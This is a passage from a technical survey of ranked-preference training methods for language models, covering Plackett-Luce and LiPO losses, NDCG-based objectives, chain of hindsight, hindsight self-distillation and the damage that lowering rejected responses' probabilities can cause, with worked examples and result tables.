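Later papers apply this loss to new data or change one part of it. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies it unchanged to ranked video captions. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model, which earlier work had tried only on pairs of responses. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) replaces the order with a probability distribution over the responses and trains the model to match it. Developers can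 then mix distributions for helpfulness, harmlessness and fluency in chosen proportions.

The table shows how strongly a Plackett-Luce loss pushes on each response in a list of eight when the model scores all of them equally, as it does at the start of training with DPO's score.

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | +0.88 | +0.73 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.12 | −0.22 | −0.72 | −1.72 |
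| First contrast only | +0.88 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| DPO on all pairs | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

The Plackett-Luce loss pushes the worst response down about twice as hard as it pushes the best one up, because the worst response appears in every contrast and loses each time. The strongest push therefore falls at the end of the list that matters least to users. The loss also raises the fifth-best response of eight, while DPO on all pairs lowers it.

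### LiPO and learning to rank

Liu, Qin and colleagues at Google borrow from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents for a query. They treat the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Each response has a score $s$, which is DPO's $g$, and a label $\psi$ between 0 and 1 for its quality. To get the labels, they sample eight responses to each prompt, have a reward model estimate the chance that each one beats each of the others, and average those chances. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length.

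Search engineers usually judge an order by its normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Every item has a gain, $G = 2^{\psi} - 1$, and an item in position $\tau$ contributes its gain divided by $\log_2(1+\tau)$:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{2^{\psi_i} - 1}{\log_2(1 + \tau_i)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

NDCG divides the gains at the first three positions by 1, 1.58 and 2, so a good item counts for less the lower it is ranked. Suppose A, B and C have labels 1, 0.5 and 0. The correct order has an NDCG of 1. The reference-relative scores give the order A, C, B, with an NDCG of 0.96. The length-normalised scores give B, C, A, with 0.72, and the summed scores give C, A, B, with 0.66. The last two orders each rank one pair in three correctly, but the summed scores have a lower NDCG because they put the worst response first.

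The loss, LiPO-λ, is DPO on all pairs with a weight on each pair:

$$L = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)} \right|$$

The positions $\tau$ come from the model's current scores, so the weights change as the model learns. Each weight is the amount by which DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. In the example, A over C has a weight of 0.37, A over B has 0.29, and B over C has 0.05. B and C are the only pair in the wrong order, but they are at the bottom of the list, so swapping them would barely improve DCG. For the same gap in gain, swapping the top two of eight responses changes DCG about twenty times as much as swapping the bottom two. Near-ties also get small weights because their gains are close. The list with labels 0.51, 0.50 and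 0.49 gets weights about fifty times smaller than the list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

Liu, Qin and colleagues use the framework to classify earlier methods. With two responses, the unweighted logistic loss is DPO. LiPO-λ still differs slightly from DPO in that case because it weights each pair by its gain gap. The hinge loss on two responses matches a later form of SLiC, which uses reference-relative scores and has no SFT term, rather than the original SLiC-HF. The paper also equates PRO with Plackett-Luce DPO and says that both ignore label values. PRO's ranking term has the same form, but it uses length-normalised scores, and its temperature does use the reward gaps.

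In ablations with T5-large (770 million parameters), Liu, Qin and colleagues held constant the gain part of the weight, the position part, or both. The full weight did best on summaries of Reddit posts and on HH. Most losses gave better results with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as lists grew.

The LiPO paper also tests the case where people supply an order but no scores, using 2,600 prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset with three ranked responses each. Each response's label is its average number of wins against the three responses in its list, counting the comparison with itself as half a win, so every list gets the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. Another language model preferred the trained model's output to the response people had ranked best for 27.1 per cent of prompts with LiPO-λ, 25.5 per cent with DPO on all pairs and 23.5 per cent with Plackett-Luce.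 The validation set has only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two or three prompts.

### Training on the order itself

The LiPO-λ loss is still a sum over pairs of responses. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) trains on NDCG directly, so that the loss reflects how close responses are to each other and does not label one of two good responses as negative. But NDCG changes only when two responses swap places. Between swaps it is flat, so it provides no gradient to train on.

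Their method, OPO, replaces the hard order with a soft one. For each position $i$ in a list of $n$, it spreads probability over the responses with

$$\text{softmax}\left( \frac{(n + 1 - 2i)\, s_j - \sum_m |s_j - s_m|}{\tau} \right)$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the result is. With A, B and C at 0.2, −0.1 and 0 and $\tau = 1$, first place goes to A with weight 0.41, to C with 0.34 and to B with 0.25. At $\tau = 0.1$, A's share rises to 0.88. OPO then rescales the table of weights so that each response's shares also add up to one, and multiplies the weighted gain at each position by that position's discount. The result changes smoothly with the scores.

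The simpler ApproxNDCG keeps the NDCG formula but estimates each response's position as one plus a smooth count of the responses that outscore it. With the recommended sharpness, the estimated positions of A, C and B are 1.01, 2.07 and 2.92.

In ablations on Qwen2-0.5B, removing the rescaling step cut the win rate against the SFT model from 64.3 to 57.3 per cent. Using the labels directly as gains, without the exponential, made little difference (63.5). Scoring only the top four of the eight positions gave 61.9, about the same as training on lists of four. A closer approximation to true NDCG made the model worse. Zhao, Wang and Yin suspect that strict ordering lowers the probability of good responses with similar labels, and that the flat stretches return as the approximation gets closer.

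*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024) also trains on a smooth version of NDCG, using a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. It aims to improve on existing methods, which produce models that order fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly. However, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy can keep rising while the win rate falls, so better ordering need not mean better answers.

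Tang and Feng change the model of human choice instead. They want to learn from whatever a labeller provides, whether a single favourite or the top few, without converting it to pairs. With a single favourite and Plackett-Luce, their loss is the first contrast alone, computed with DPO's scores. Their second option is a Mallows model, which assumes that people's rankings scatter around one central order and become rarer the further they lie from it. For a labeller who ranks the top $k$ of a set $S$, the loss is

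$$L = -\log \phi(x) \left( \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (|S| - i)\, \sigma\big(g(y_{i+1}) - g(y_i)\big) + \sum_{j>k} \sigma\big(g(y_j) - g(y_k)\big) \right)$$

$\phi(x)$, between 0 and 1, measures how scattered people's rankings are for the prompt, so prompts on which people agree count for more. Each $\sigma$ term is close to 1 when the model scores the worse response well above the better one. With eight responses, a mistake between the top two counts seven times as much as a mistake in the tail. Responses below position $k$ are compared only with response $k$, so nobody has to rank them and errors in their order cannot affect the loss. Each $\sigma$ term also flattens when the model's scores strongly contradict a label. At a score gap of 5 in the wrong direction, its gradient is 0.007, against 0.99 for DPO's loss on the same scale. This limits the effect of mislabelled pairs, but it also slows learning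 on pairs that the model has badly wrong.

### Rankings that encode more than quality

A ranked list can also combine preferences about quality and language. Models trained mostly on English often answer in English when the user writes in another language, and preference data outside English are scarce. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts four responses to each non-English prompt in a fixed order: preferred in the user's language, preferred in English, rejected in the user's language, and rejected in English. The English pair is meant to guide learning in the weaker language, while the top position still rewards answering in the language of the prompt.

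The loss is LiPO's with an SFT term on the top response and a different position factor in the pair weights. The weight for two responses $d$ places apart is their gain gap times a position factor of $1/\log_2(1+d) - 1/\log_2(2+d)$. This factor is 0.37 for neighbours anywhere in the list and 0.07 for the first and last of four responses, compared with 0.57 for the first and last of four in LiPO.

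Lee and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 2,700 translated examples in each of five languages. GPT-5 compared their answers with those of the SFT model. In Swahili, Llama-3-8B had a length-corrected win rate of 61.8 per cent after training with the ranking loss and 46.2 per cent after DPO on pairs in both languages. In Chinese, the rates were closer, at 62.5 and 60.2 per cent. In Swahili and Bengali, the two languages with the least data, Llama-2-7B stayed below 50 per cent with every method, so preference training made it worse than SFT alone.

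Win rates dropped noticeably when Lee and colleagues gave every pair the same weight. They attribute this to a return of the bias towards English. The unweighted loss still contains every pair in the same order, so the weights make the difference. Training on four responses per prompt also takes more computation per step than training on a pair, a trade-off they accept.

A list's order can also come from the responses' attributes. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, take this approach for programming questions on Stack Exchange, because ranked labels are expensive and answers can be good in different ways. They combine an answer's similarity in meaning to the question with its popularity, adjusted for its age. Their loss resembles PRO's, but it keeps all responses in every contrast, with weights set by the attributes.

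On LLaMA2-7B, removing popularity lowered PrefHit, the paper's own preference measure, from 34.8 to 29.4 per cent. Removing the SFT term on the top answer lowered it to 30.4, and removing the ranking loss lowered it to 32.6. The method needs no labels made for training, but popularity, the component whose removal lowered the score most, is itself a human judgement.

### When lists beat pairs

Experiments on lists often change the number of responses and the loss at the same time. Zhao, Wang and Yin separated them. They ranked eight responses per prompt with a reward model and trained with DPO on different selections of pairs, as well as with listwise losses. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to the SFT model's.

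| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, reward-model judge | Mistral-7B, reward-model judge | Mistral-7B, GPT-4 judge on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst only | 60.8 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 60.3 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| LiPO's weighted pairs | 62.3 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| Plackett-Luce with DPO's score | 63.0 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| OPO | 64.3 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

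For Mistral-7B, most of the gain comes from using more of the responses. DPO improves by 12 points on both tests when the best response is compared with all seven others instead of only the worst, and the listwise losses score within a few points of that result. The single-pair run also used a different $\beta$. The test sets have 1,968 and 805 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of about one point. OPO's lead over the best pairwise selection is within the noise in two of the columns, and OPO trails in the other. Zhao, Wang and Yin attribute the gain to the worst of eight responses often being trivially bad, so that the model learns little from it. Song and colleagues' test of list length suggests that extra responses keep helping only when they are good or varied.

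Errors in the lower ranks do limited harm under Plackett-Luce at the start of training. If a labeller swaps the two worst of eight responses, their pushes of −0.72 and −1.72 are swapped, but both scores still go down. Fitting the wrong order there also uses training effort that could have gone to the top ranks. LiPO's weights and Tang and Feng's top-$k$ loss both reduce this waste. Ties are a bigger problem for a loss that uses only the order, because one of two equal responses must be placed first, and the model is then trained to separate them. In tests by Liu, Qin and colleagues, Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all pairs, which they attribute to Plackett-Luce ignoring label values.

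Errors at the top are more serious, and longer lists can make them more likely. When a reward model ranks many samples, the one it puts first may owe its place to a scoring error. Wu and colleagues design a loss for unreliable rankings:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{PL-DPO}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho \max_{\text{rankings}} L_{\text{PL-DPO}}$$

The setting $\rho$ is the share of probability that the loss assigns to the worst possible ranking. Eight responses can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order is always the reverse of the model's current one, so one sort finds it. The loss term for this ranking grows as the model becomes more confident, which limits how far the model separates the scores.

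For a pair in the right order with $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is the same as if one label in ten were wrong. It reaches its minimum at a gap of 2.2, or 22 in log-probability with $\beta = 0.1$, which is also the gap that minimises the DPO loss if 90 per cent of people agree on the order. In the experiments, the robust loss roughly matched the ordinary one on clean labels and helped most when the errors fell on the top ranks. The robust loss also made longer lists more reliable when the model generated its own lists during training. The convergence proofs assume a much simpler type of model than a neural network.

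Disagreement between people is a different problem, because no single order is correct. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that Plackett-Luce is mathematically the same as the Cox model, which medical statisticians use for survival times. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks stays constant over time. Plackett-Luce likewise assumes that one response's advantage over another is the same all along the rating scale, which does not hold for a polarising response.

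Suppose half of the labellers rank one response first of three and half rank it last, while the other two responses are equally bland. The polarising response wins half of its direct comparisons, so a pairwise loss gives it the same score as the bland ones. Plackett-Luce fitted to the full lists scores it lower and predicts that it wins only 44 per cent of its direct comparisons, because last places affect the loss more than first places do. Nagpal suggests that where people also gave absolute ratings, developers could use them to estimate the whole distribution of each response's ratings, and so estimate relative preference better.

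## Chain of hindsight: training on ranked responses as text

Chain of hindsight (CoH) states the ranking in words in the training text, instead of comparing scores as RRHF, DPO, PRO and LiPO do. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) proposed it in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* as a way to learn from both good and bad responses without reinforcement learning. The method relies on the model having learned the meaning of phrases such as "a bad answer" in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to connect those phrases to the right kinds of text.

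### Building a hindsight sequence

In the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) train on three sets of human comparisons: the HH dialogues, 19,578 pairs of answers from OpenAI's WebGPT project, and pairs of summaries. For each pair, the program picks a template at random and fills in the two responses. One template reads "A bad answer is {negative}, a good answer is {positive}", and another puts a helpful assistant's response before an unhelpful one's. The templates depend on the task, and their words come from the ratings. Nobody writes comments on individual responses, although the method would allow it.

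By default, the code that Liu and colleagues released builds four kinds of sequence from a pair, with p for the positive response and n for the negative. In the running example, people ranked A above B above C, and the responses have 20, 40 and 10 tokens. The table shows the sequences for the pair of A and C. Its last two columns count the tokens that would enter the loss under two readings of the paper.

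| Type | Text after the prompt | Loss on every response | Loss on the last response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Good: A | 20 | 20 |
| n | Bad: C | 10 | 10 |
| pn | Good: A Bad: C | 30 | 10 |
| np | Bad: C Good: A | 30 | 20 |

The printed templates hold two responses, but the same style could put all three ranked responses into one text: the prompt, then "Worst:" and C, "Better:" and B, "Best:" and A. A loss averaged over all 70 response tokens would give B 57 per cent of the weight because B is the longest. A developer who writes long chains therefore has to decide whether to weight each token or each response equally.

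### Which tokens carry the loss

With $x_i$ for the tokens of the whole sequence, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i m_i \log \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad N = \sum_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for tokens inside a response and 0 for the rest. The paper puts this mask inside a product of probabilities, where a single zero would make the whole product zero, so an implementation needs the masked sum. Liu and colleagues leave out the feedback words because training on them hinders generation later. A model that had learned to predict "Bad:" after a good answer might well finish its own answers that way.

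The paper is inconsistent about which responses count toward the loss. Liu and colleagues describe a mask that trains the model to predict every model-generated token, including those in bad and earlier responses, but they also describe averaging the loss over the last response in the sequence. The guide to their code supports the first reading. It describes a run with only the types p and n as a variant that conditions on feedback "but not predicting sequence of outputs", which implies that the default run does predict the whole sequence. The guide is indirect evidence because the data-preparation script builds the sequences and determines which reading is correct, so anyone reproducing the method should print the mask for a few sequences before training.

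The choice matters less than it seems to, because bad responses are training targets either way. With all four types in the data, A and C each enter the loss in three sequences under the first reading and two under the second. The choice does affect how often the model practises the situation it will meet in use, where "Good" directly follows the prompt with no earlier response. That is the case for two of A's three appearances in the loss under the first reading and one of two under the second.

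### Copying, forgetting and the label at inference

Two responses to one prompt often share much of their wording, and Liu and colleagues give the HH dataset as an example. When the model predicts one response with the other already in the text, it can lower its loss by copying the shared parts, without learning what makes an answer good. To make copying harder, they hide a random 0 to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens at each step. In a 200-token response, this hides at most about ten tokens, so the model can still copy the rest.

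They also add the ordinary loss on pretraining text, to preserve general language ability, and give all their baselines the same term. The published training command takes this text from C4, a public collection of web pages. Unlike DPO's reference model, this term needs no second copy of the weights, but it restrains the model only on web text and leaves its answers to the training prompts free to change.

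To use the trained model, a developer puts the positive label between the prompt and the response. The paper's method section uses "Good", its introduction uses "A helpful answer", and the chat server in the code inserts "An helpful answer:". Training uses several templates, so more than one phrase should work, but the safest choice is one copied exactly from the training data.

### What differs from a ranking loss

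A ranking loss makes the rejected response less likely relative to the preferred one. CoH makes both more likely, each under its own label. Suppose that the log-probabilities of A and C after the prompt were −30 and −12 under either label before training, and that training then produces these values:

| Label before the response | A (best) | C (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −26 | −14 |
| Bad | −33 | −9 |
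| None | −30 | −12 |

Only two of the six log-probabilities enter the loss of the single-response sequences: A under "Good", which has risen by 4, and C under "Bad", which has risen by 3. Any change in the others comes from the parameters that all the predictions share. The labels now separate the responses, since "Good" raises A's log-probability by 7 compared with "Bad" and lowers C's by 5. But C is still far more probable than A under "Good", and CoH has no term that compares the two. Without a label, the log-probabilities have not changed, and the loss has no term for them.

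A CoH model's ranking accuracy therefore depends on both the label and the choice of score. In the example, the model orders A and C wrongly by summed score under "Good" but correctly by the difference between its scores under the two labels.

The lack of a comparison also limits how far the model can move. Suppose every pair for a prompt contains the same two responses, the source writes them equally often, and 75 per cent of people prefer the first. After the prompt and "Good", a model that fits the data perfectly will write the first response three times as often as the second, because the first was preferred three times as often. DPO has the same target only at $\beta = 1$. At the usual smaller values, its target favours the first response much more strongly.

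Plain SFT on the preferred responses has the same three-to-one target, so in the ideal case the bad responses add nothing to what the model writes after the prompt and "Good". Any benefit has to come from imperfect learning. The same parameters predict text under both labels, so training on bad text may help the model learn which features belong to which label. This would explain why CoH depends on model size. Liu and colleagues found that CoH did slightly worse than SFT on small models, but gained an advantage as models grew. A small model has less capacity to spare for imitating bad answers, and probably a weaker grasp of what the labels mean.

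Unlikelihood training, one of the baselines for CoH, also uses the rejected responses, but it adds a loss that directly lowers their probability. Human raters comparing summaries preferred CoH's in 61.7 per cent of cases and the unlikelihood model's in 21.4 per cent. Lowering a response's probability without any limit tied to a better response can damage a model, so CoH's advantage over this crude method is little evidence about ranking losses.

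### Conditional training and the two ablations

CoH is one of several methods that train on text together with feedback about it. The most similar is conditional SFT, which puts a feedback label before a single response. Liu and colleagues trace conditional SFT to the Decision Transformer, which treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction and conditions on the desired result. In the CoH code, choosing only the types p and n gives essentially the same method as conditional SFT.

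Comparing the two therefore tests whether the chain itself is useful. Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, the raters preferred CoH's summary in 42.3 per cent of comparisons and the conditional SFT model's in 29.6, with ties in the rest. CoH led by between 11 and 15 points on each criterion. Users never show the finished model an earlier response, so training on a bad answer followed by a better one in the same text must have taught the model something that carried over to the single-response case, unless the extra sequences helped only by giving it more training text.

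The other ablation removed the natural-language feedback. Raters preferred the model trained with it in 15.1 per cent of comparisons, preferred the model trained without it in 10.6 per cent, and called 74.3 per cent ties. With so many ties, a 4.5-point lead needs roughly 500 comparisons before it clearly exceeds chance. Even if the effect is real, it is small, as one would expect of templates generated from ratings. The phrases "a good summary" and "a worse summary" contain only the order of the two responses, so richer wording can only help the model make better use of the same information.

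Two other methods from 2023 also put judgements of quality into the training text, but in different places from CoH. Hindsight instruction relabelling changes the instruction to match the response. If a model is asked for a correct solution and writes a wrong one, the training program replaces the request with one for a wrong solution. The method then needs only supervised training, as CoH does, and it can use the model's own failures. Pretraining conditioned on preferences adds the judgements earlier, while the model is learning the language. A reward model scores segments of the pretraining text, each segment gets a marker for good or bad, and the model learns what the markers mean. The developer then puts the good marker before a prompt, as a CoH user writes "Good".

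With all these methods, the user has to include a label in the prompt to get the improved behaviour. Without the label, the model may behave much as it did before training.

### Training the model to manage without the feedback

A group of methods from 2026 addresses this gap. A language model usually answers better when its prompt includes feedback on an earlier attempt. Hindsight self-distillation trains the model to give the improved answer without the feedback.

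Distillation normally means training a smaller model, the student, to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. Here one model plays both parts, as Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, explain. The student receives only the question $x$ and writes an attempt $y$. The teacher, which is the same model or a recent or frozen copy of it, receives the question together with some context $c$, such as a critique of the attempt. It writes nothing. Instead it assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote. Training moves the student's probabilities at every position towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed during the update:

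$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

For this form of the loss, the push on each token the student wrote is proportional to

$$a_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a student model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and gives the token "54" a probability of 0.6. With a critique in its prompt, the model gives the same token a probability of 0.03, so $a_t$ is −3.0 and training strongly lowers the token's probability. An ordinary connecting word whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55 gets +0.1, so training barely changes it. The sum of these terms over a response is the response's log-probability with the feedback minus its log-probability without it. DPO's reference-relative score is also a difference of log-probabilities, but it compares two models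 on one prompt, whereas self-distillation compares the same model on two prompts.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives much coarser guidance. Its usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at a question, marks each as right or wrong, and makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. It gives every token in an attempt the same weight, including the correct steps before a mistake. If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

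CoH and self-distillation both condition a model on text about a response, but recent papers trace self-distillation to other work. Kara and Ersoy's background section starts from knowledge distillation, which dates from 2015, and from reinforcement learning. The related-work sections of two other 2026 papers, on agents and on puzzles, cover distillation and reinforcement learning with feedback but do not mention CoH. These accounts give no evidence that self-distillation developed from CoH.

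### Why the form of the feedback matters

Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve mathematics problems and varied only the teacher's context, which was either a complete reference solution or a critique from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. They gave QwQ-32B the reference solution and the student's attempt, and told it to copy the student's correct steps word for word and rewrite only the faulty ones. The baseline was GRPO with eight attempts per question.

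| Method | Share of answers correct | Problems solved by majority vote | Problems solved at least once in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Self-distillation, step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The step-aligned critique beat GRPO by 16.11 points on the share of correct answers. On 30 problems with 12 attempts each, it gave 129 correct answers out of 360, against 71 for GRPO. By majority vote, the step-aligned critique got 17 problems right, against 13 for the reference solution. Kara and Ersoy picked each method's best checkpoint separately for each measure, on the same test problems, which inflates every figure. The gap between self-distillation and GRPO was about 8 points at the end of training.

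The set-up favoured self-distillation in other ways. The experiments used only problems that the small model had solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts, on the grounds that self-distillation has most to offer on hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight attempts in a group fail about two times in three, and GRPO then learns nothing from that group. The critic also received the reference solution, whereas GRPO received only a right-or-wrong score for each attempt. The headline gap therefore reflects both the algorithm and much richer information. The comparison between the two forms of context is cleaner, because both used the same algorithm, student and settings.

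They explain the difference with plots of $a_t$. A reference solution reaches the right answer by a different route, with different notation and phrasing. A teacher that sees it gives lower probability to almost every token of the student's attempt, even when the attempt is correct, so training mixes real corrections with differences in style. With the step-aligned critique, the large negative values of $a_t$ cluster just after the error, and the correct steps before it receive small positive values.

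Copying produces part of this pattern. When the critic repeated correct steps verbatim, the teacher gave them high probability because its prompt contained the same words. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher drifted away from the student's wording and the correct steps came out negative. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the copying comes from induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that it will continue the same way. CoH used random masking to reduce copying, whereas here the developers rely on it.

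The teacher therefore does not judge the steps itself and reinforces whatever the critic repeats, even a wrong step. In these experiments the critic had the reference solution, and the researchers had excluded problems it couldn't solve. Feedback from an ordinary user would have neither safeguard. The researchers' own runs also minimised the KL divergence in the other direction, from teacher to student, so the plots show which tokens the feedback favours rather than the exact updates.

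### Learning from a second attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use the feedback to obtain better text to train on. The model makes a first attempt, receives a critique and writes a second attempt. Training then raises the probability of the second attempt given only the original question. When the researchers instead applied reinforcement learning to the whole exchange, the second attempts improved but the first attempts barely did, because the model learned to use a critique but not to answer better without one.

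Whether this works depends partly on the weight given to each second attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues set this to the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts, so learning continues until the first attempts catch up. Subtracting the average reward of the other second attempts would often give no update, because the weights are all zero when every second attempt in a group is correct. With a success rate of 95 per cent and groups of eight, this happens in about two groups in three, even if the first attempts are still poor.

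The second attempt was also generated from a prompt that included the feedback, but the model is trained to produce it from a prompt without the feedback. The exact statistical correction weights each example by its probability without the feedback divided by its probability with it. Over a long response, that ratio can become extremely large or small, which makes the updates erratic. Dropping the correction introduces a bias but gave more stable training and better results.

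They report that this method and a companion method, which adds a loss for predicting the critique, both beat standard GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. CoH, by contrast, masks the feedback words out of the loss because predicting them harmed generation. The results probably differ because a fixed label such as "Bad" gives the model almost nothing to learn, whereas a critique that identifies a mistake contains information about the task.

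### Doubts from agents and puzzles

Agents act by calling tools or running code, and their feedback comes from the environment as an error message, a search result or a changed record. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* that giving this feedback to the teacher yields only modest gains. An error message describes the result of an action, but the teacher still has to work out what action would have been better.

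Their remedy, SELF, adds a second task in which the same model predicts the environment's reply to each action. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and AppWorld, where the model completes tasks across several apps by writing code. The baselines were GRPO, which trains on rewards, and SDPO, an earlier self-distillation method that conditions the teacher on feedback alone. SELF beat SDPO by 6.4 points on τ-bench and 10.7 on AppWorld, and beat GRPO by 4.1 and 3.6. SDPO therefore trailed GRPO by 2.3 points on τ-bench and 7.1 on AppWorld, though unlike GRPO it needs no reward.

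Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *H2SD*, found much the same on logic puzzles and mathematics, where a stronger model wrote the teacher a hint containing key steps and the final answer. They warn that a teacher given the answer can leak it into every token it scores, so the student learns to imitate predictions it cannot justify from the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent; the overall figure averages the scores on three kinds of puzzle and on mathematics.

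| Method | Qwen3-30B, overall | Qwen3-30B, mathematics | Qwen3-14B, overall | Qwen3-14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.9 | 61.7 | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| GRPO | 36.6 | 69.2 | 27.2 | 71.6 |
| Plain self-distillation | 33.4 | 63.4 | 24.0 | 65.7 |
| H2SD | 50.1 | 69.9 | 36.5 | 72.3 |

The effect of plain self-distillation varied widely between puzzles, which the overall averages don't show. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0 to 11.7 per cent on Arrow Maze, where GRPO brought little improvement, but lowered it from 15.7 to 0.8 per cent on Calcudoku, a Sudoku-like puzzle with arithmetic constraints.

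These results conflict with those of Kara and Ersoy, whose student beat GRPO even with a plain reference solution. Their model was about a tenth of the size, their test set was tiny, and they chose problems on which GRPO was likely to struggle. Cai and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks include problems that the models already usually solved, where GRPO gets a useful signal from most groups of attempts. Self-distillation probably helps most when success is rare and the feedback addresses the student's own steps.

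When an attempt is correct, H2SD uses the reward to set the direction of the update, and the teacher only adjusts its size at each token, within fixed limits. The teacher is given the student's correct response and an instruction to rephrase it, so it tends to favour the student's wording, as in Kara and Ersoy's critiques. When an attempt fails, H2SD moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher given the hint. Using the hint only for failures avoids disturbing answers that were already right. Most of the gain came from the puzzles, especially Sudoku, where Qwen3-30B reached 62.5 per cent with H2SD and 26.0 with the best baseline. On mathematics, H2SD led GRPO by less than one point on both models.

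## Preventing damage to the model during training

Chain of hindsight only raises the probability of the responses it trains on, and it labels the bad ones as bad. Ranking losses and DPO also lower the probability of worse responses, which can damage the model. Bad responses are often fluent and share most of their words with good ones, so lowering their probability can weaken the model's ability to write good ones.

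### Why lowering a probability is risky

A log-probability cannot exceed zero but has no lower bound. In the running example, A has a summed score of −30 and C has −12. Training can increase the gap, A's score minus C's, by at most 30 if it makes A more likely, but by any amount if it makes C less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the logarithm is steepest near zero, so the rejected response can dominate DPO's loss. Raising a preferred response's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02 to the gap, whereas lowering a rejected one's from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69.

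Shared wording causes a different problem when scores are normalised by length. Suppose two responses open with the same tokens. The ranking loss pushes the probability of those tokens both up and down, and these pushes cancel exactly with summed scores, but with length-normalised scores they cancel only if the responses are equally long. If the better response has 40 tokens and the worse one has 20, the loss pushes each shared token up with a slope of 1/40 and down with a slope of 1/20, so the opening of the better response becomes less likely. RRHF's SFT term easily outweighs this effect if the implementation sums the term over tokens. SimPO uses the same scores but has no SFT term to offset the effect.

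When a rejected response loses probability, that probability must go to other texts, and a pairwise loss doesn't direct it to the preferred response. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO update can move it to other bad responses, especially those that already had a high probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a similar "squeezing effect", in which DPO takes probability from nearly all responses and concentrates it on the one the model was most confident in. In both accounts, the outcome depends on the starting model. Pan and colleagues point out that the DPO loss contains no signal to raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data, so such an answer can gain probability only by accident.

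### Ranking without enough restraint

PRO without its SFT term is the clearest early example of damage during training. Song and colleagues scored the answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and with their evaluation reward model, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for LLaMA-7B after training on HH pairs and on the same pairs with one added response from Alpaca or ChatGPT.

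| Loss | BLEU, pairs | Reward, pairs | BLEU, with Alpaca | Reward, with Alpaca | BLEU, with ChatGPT | Reward, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 21.54 | 55.35 | 22.11 | 58.72 | 23.07 | 67.97 |
| No SFT term | 9.85 | 53.25 | 18.29 | 59.71 | 21.84 | 67.84 |
| No SFT term or temperature | 5.14 | 46.17 | 2.05 | 32.33 | 6.25 | 43.16 |

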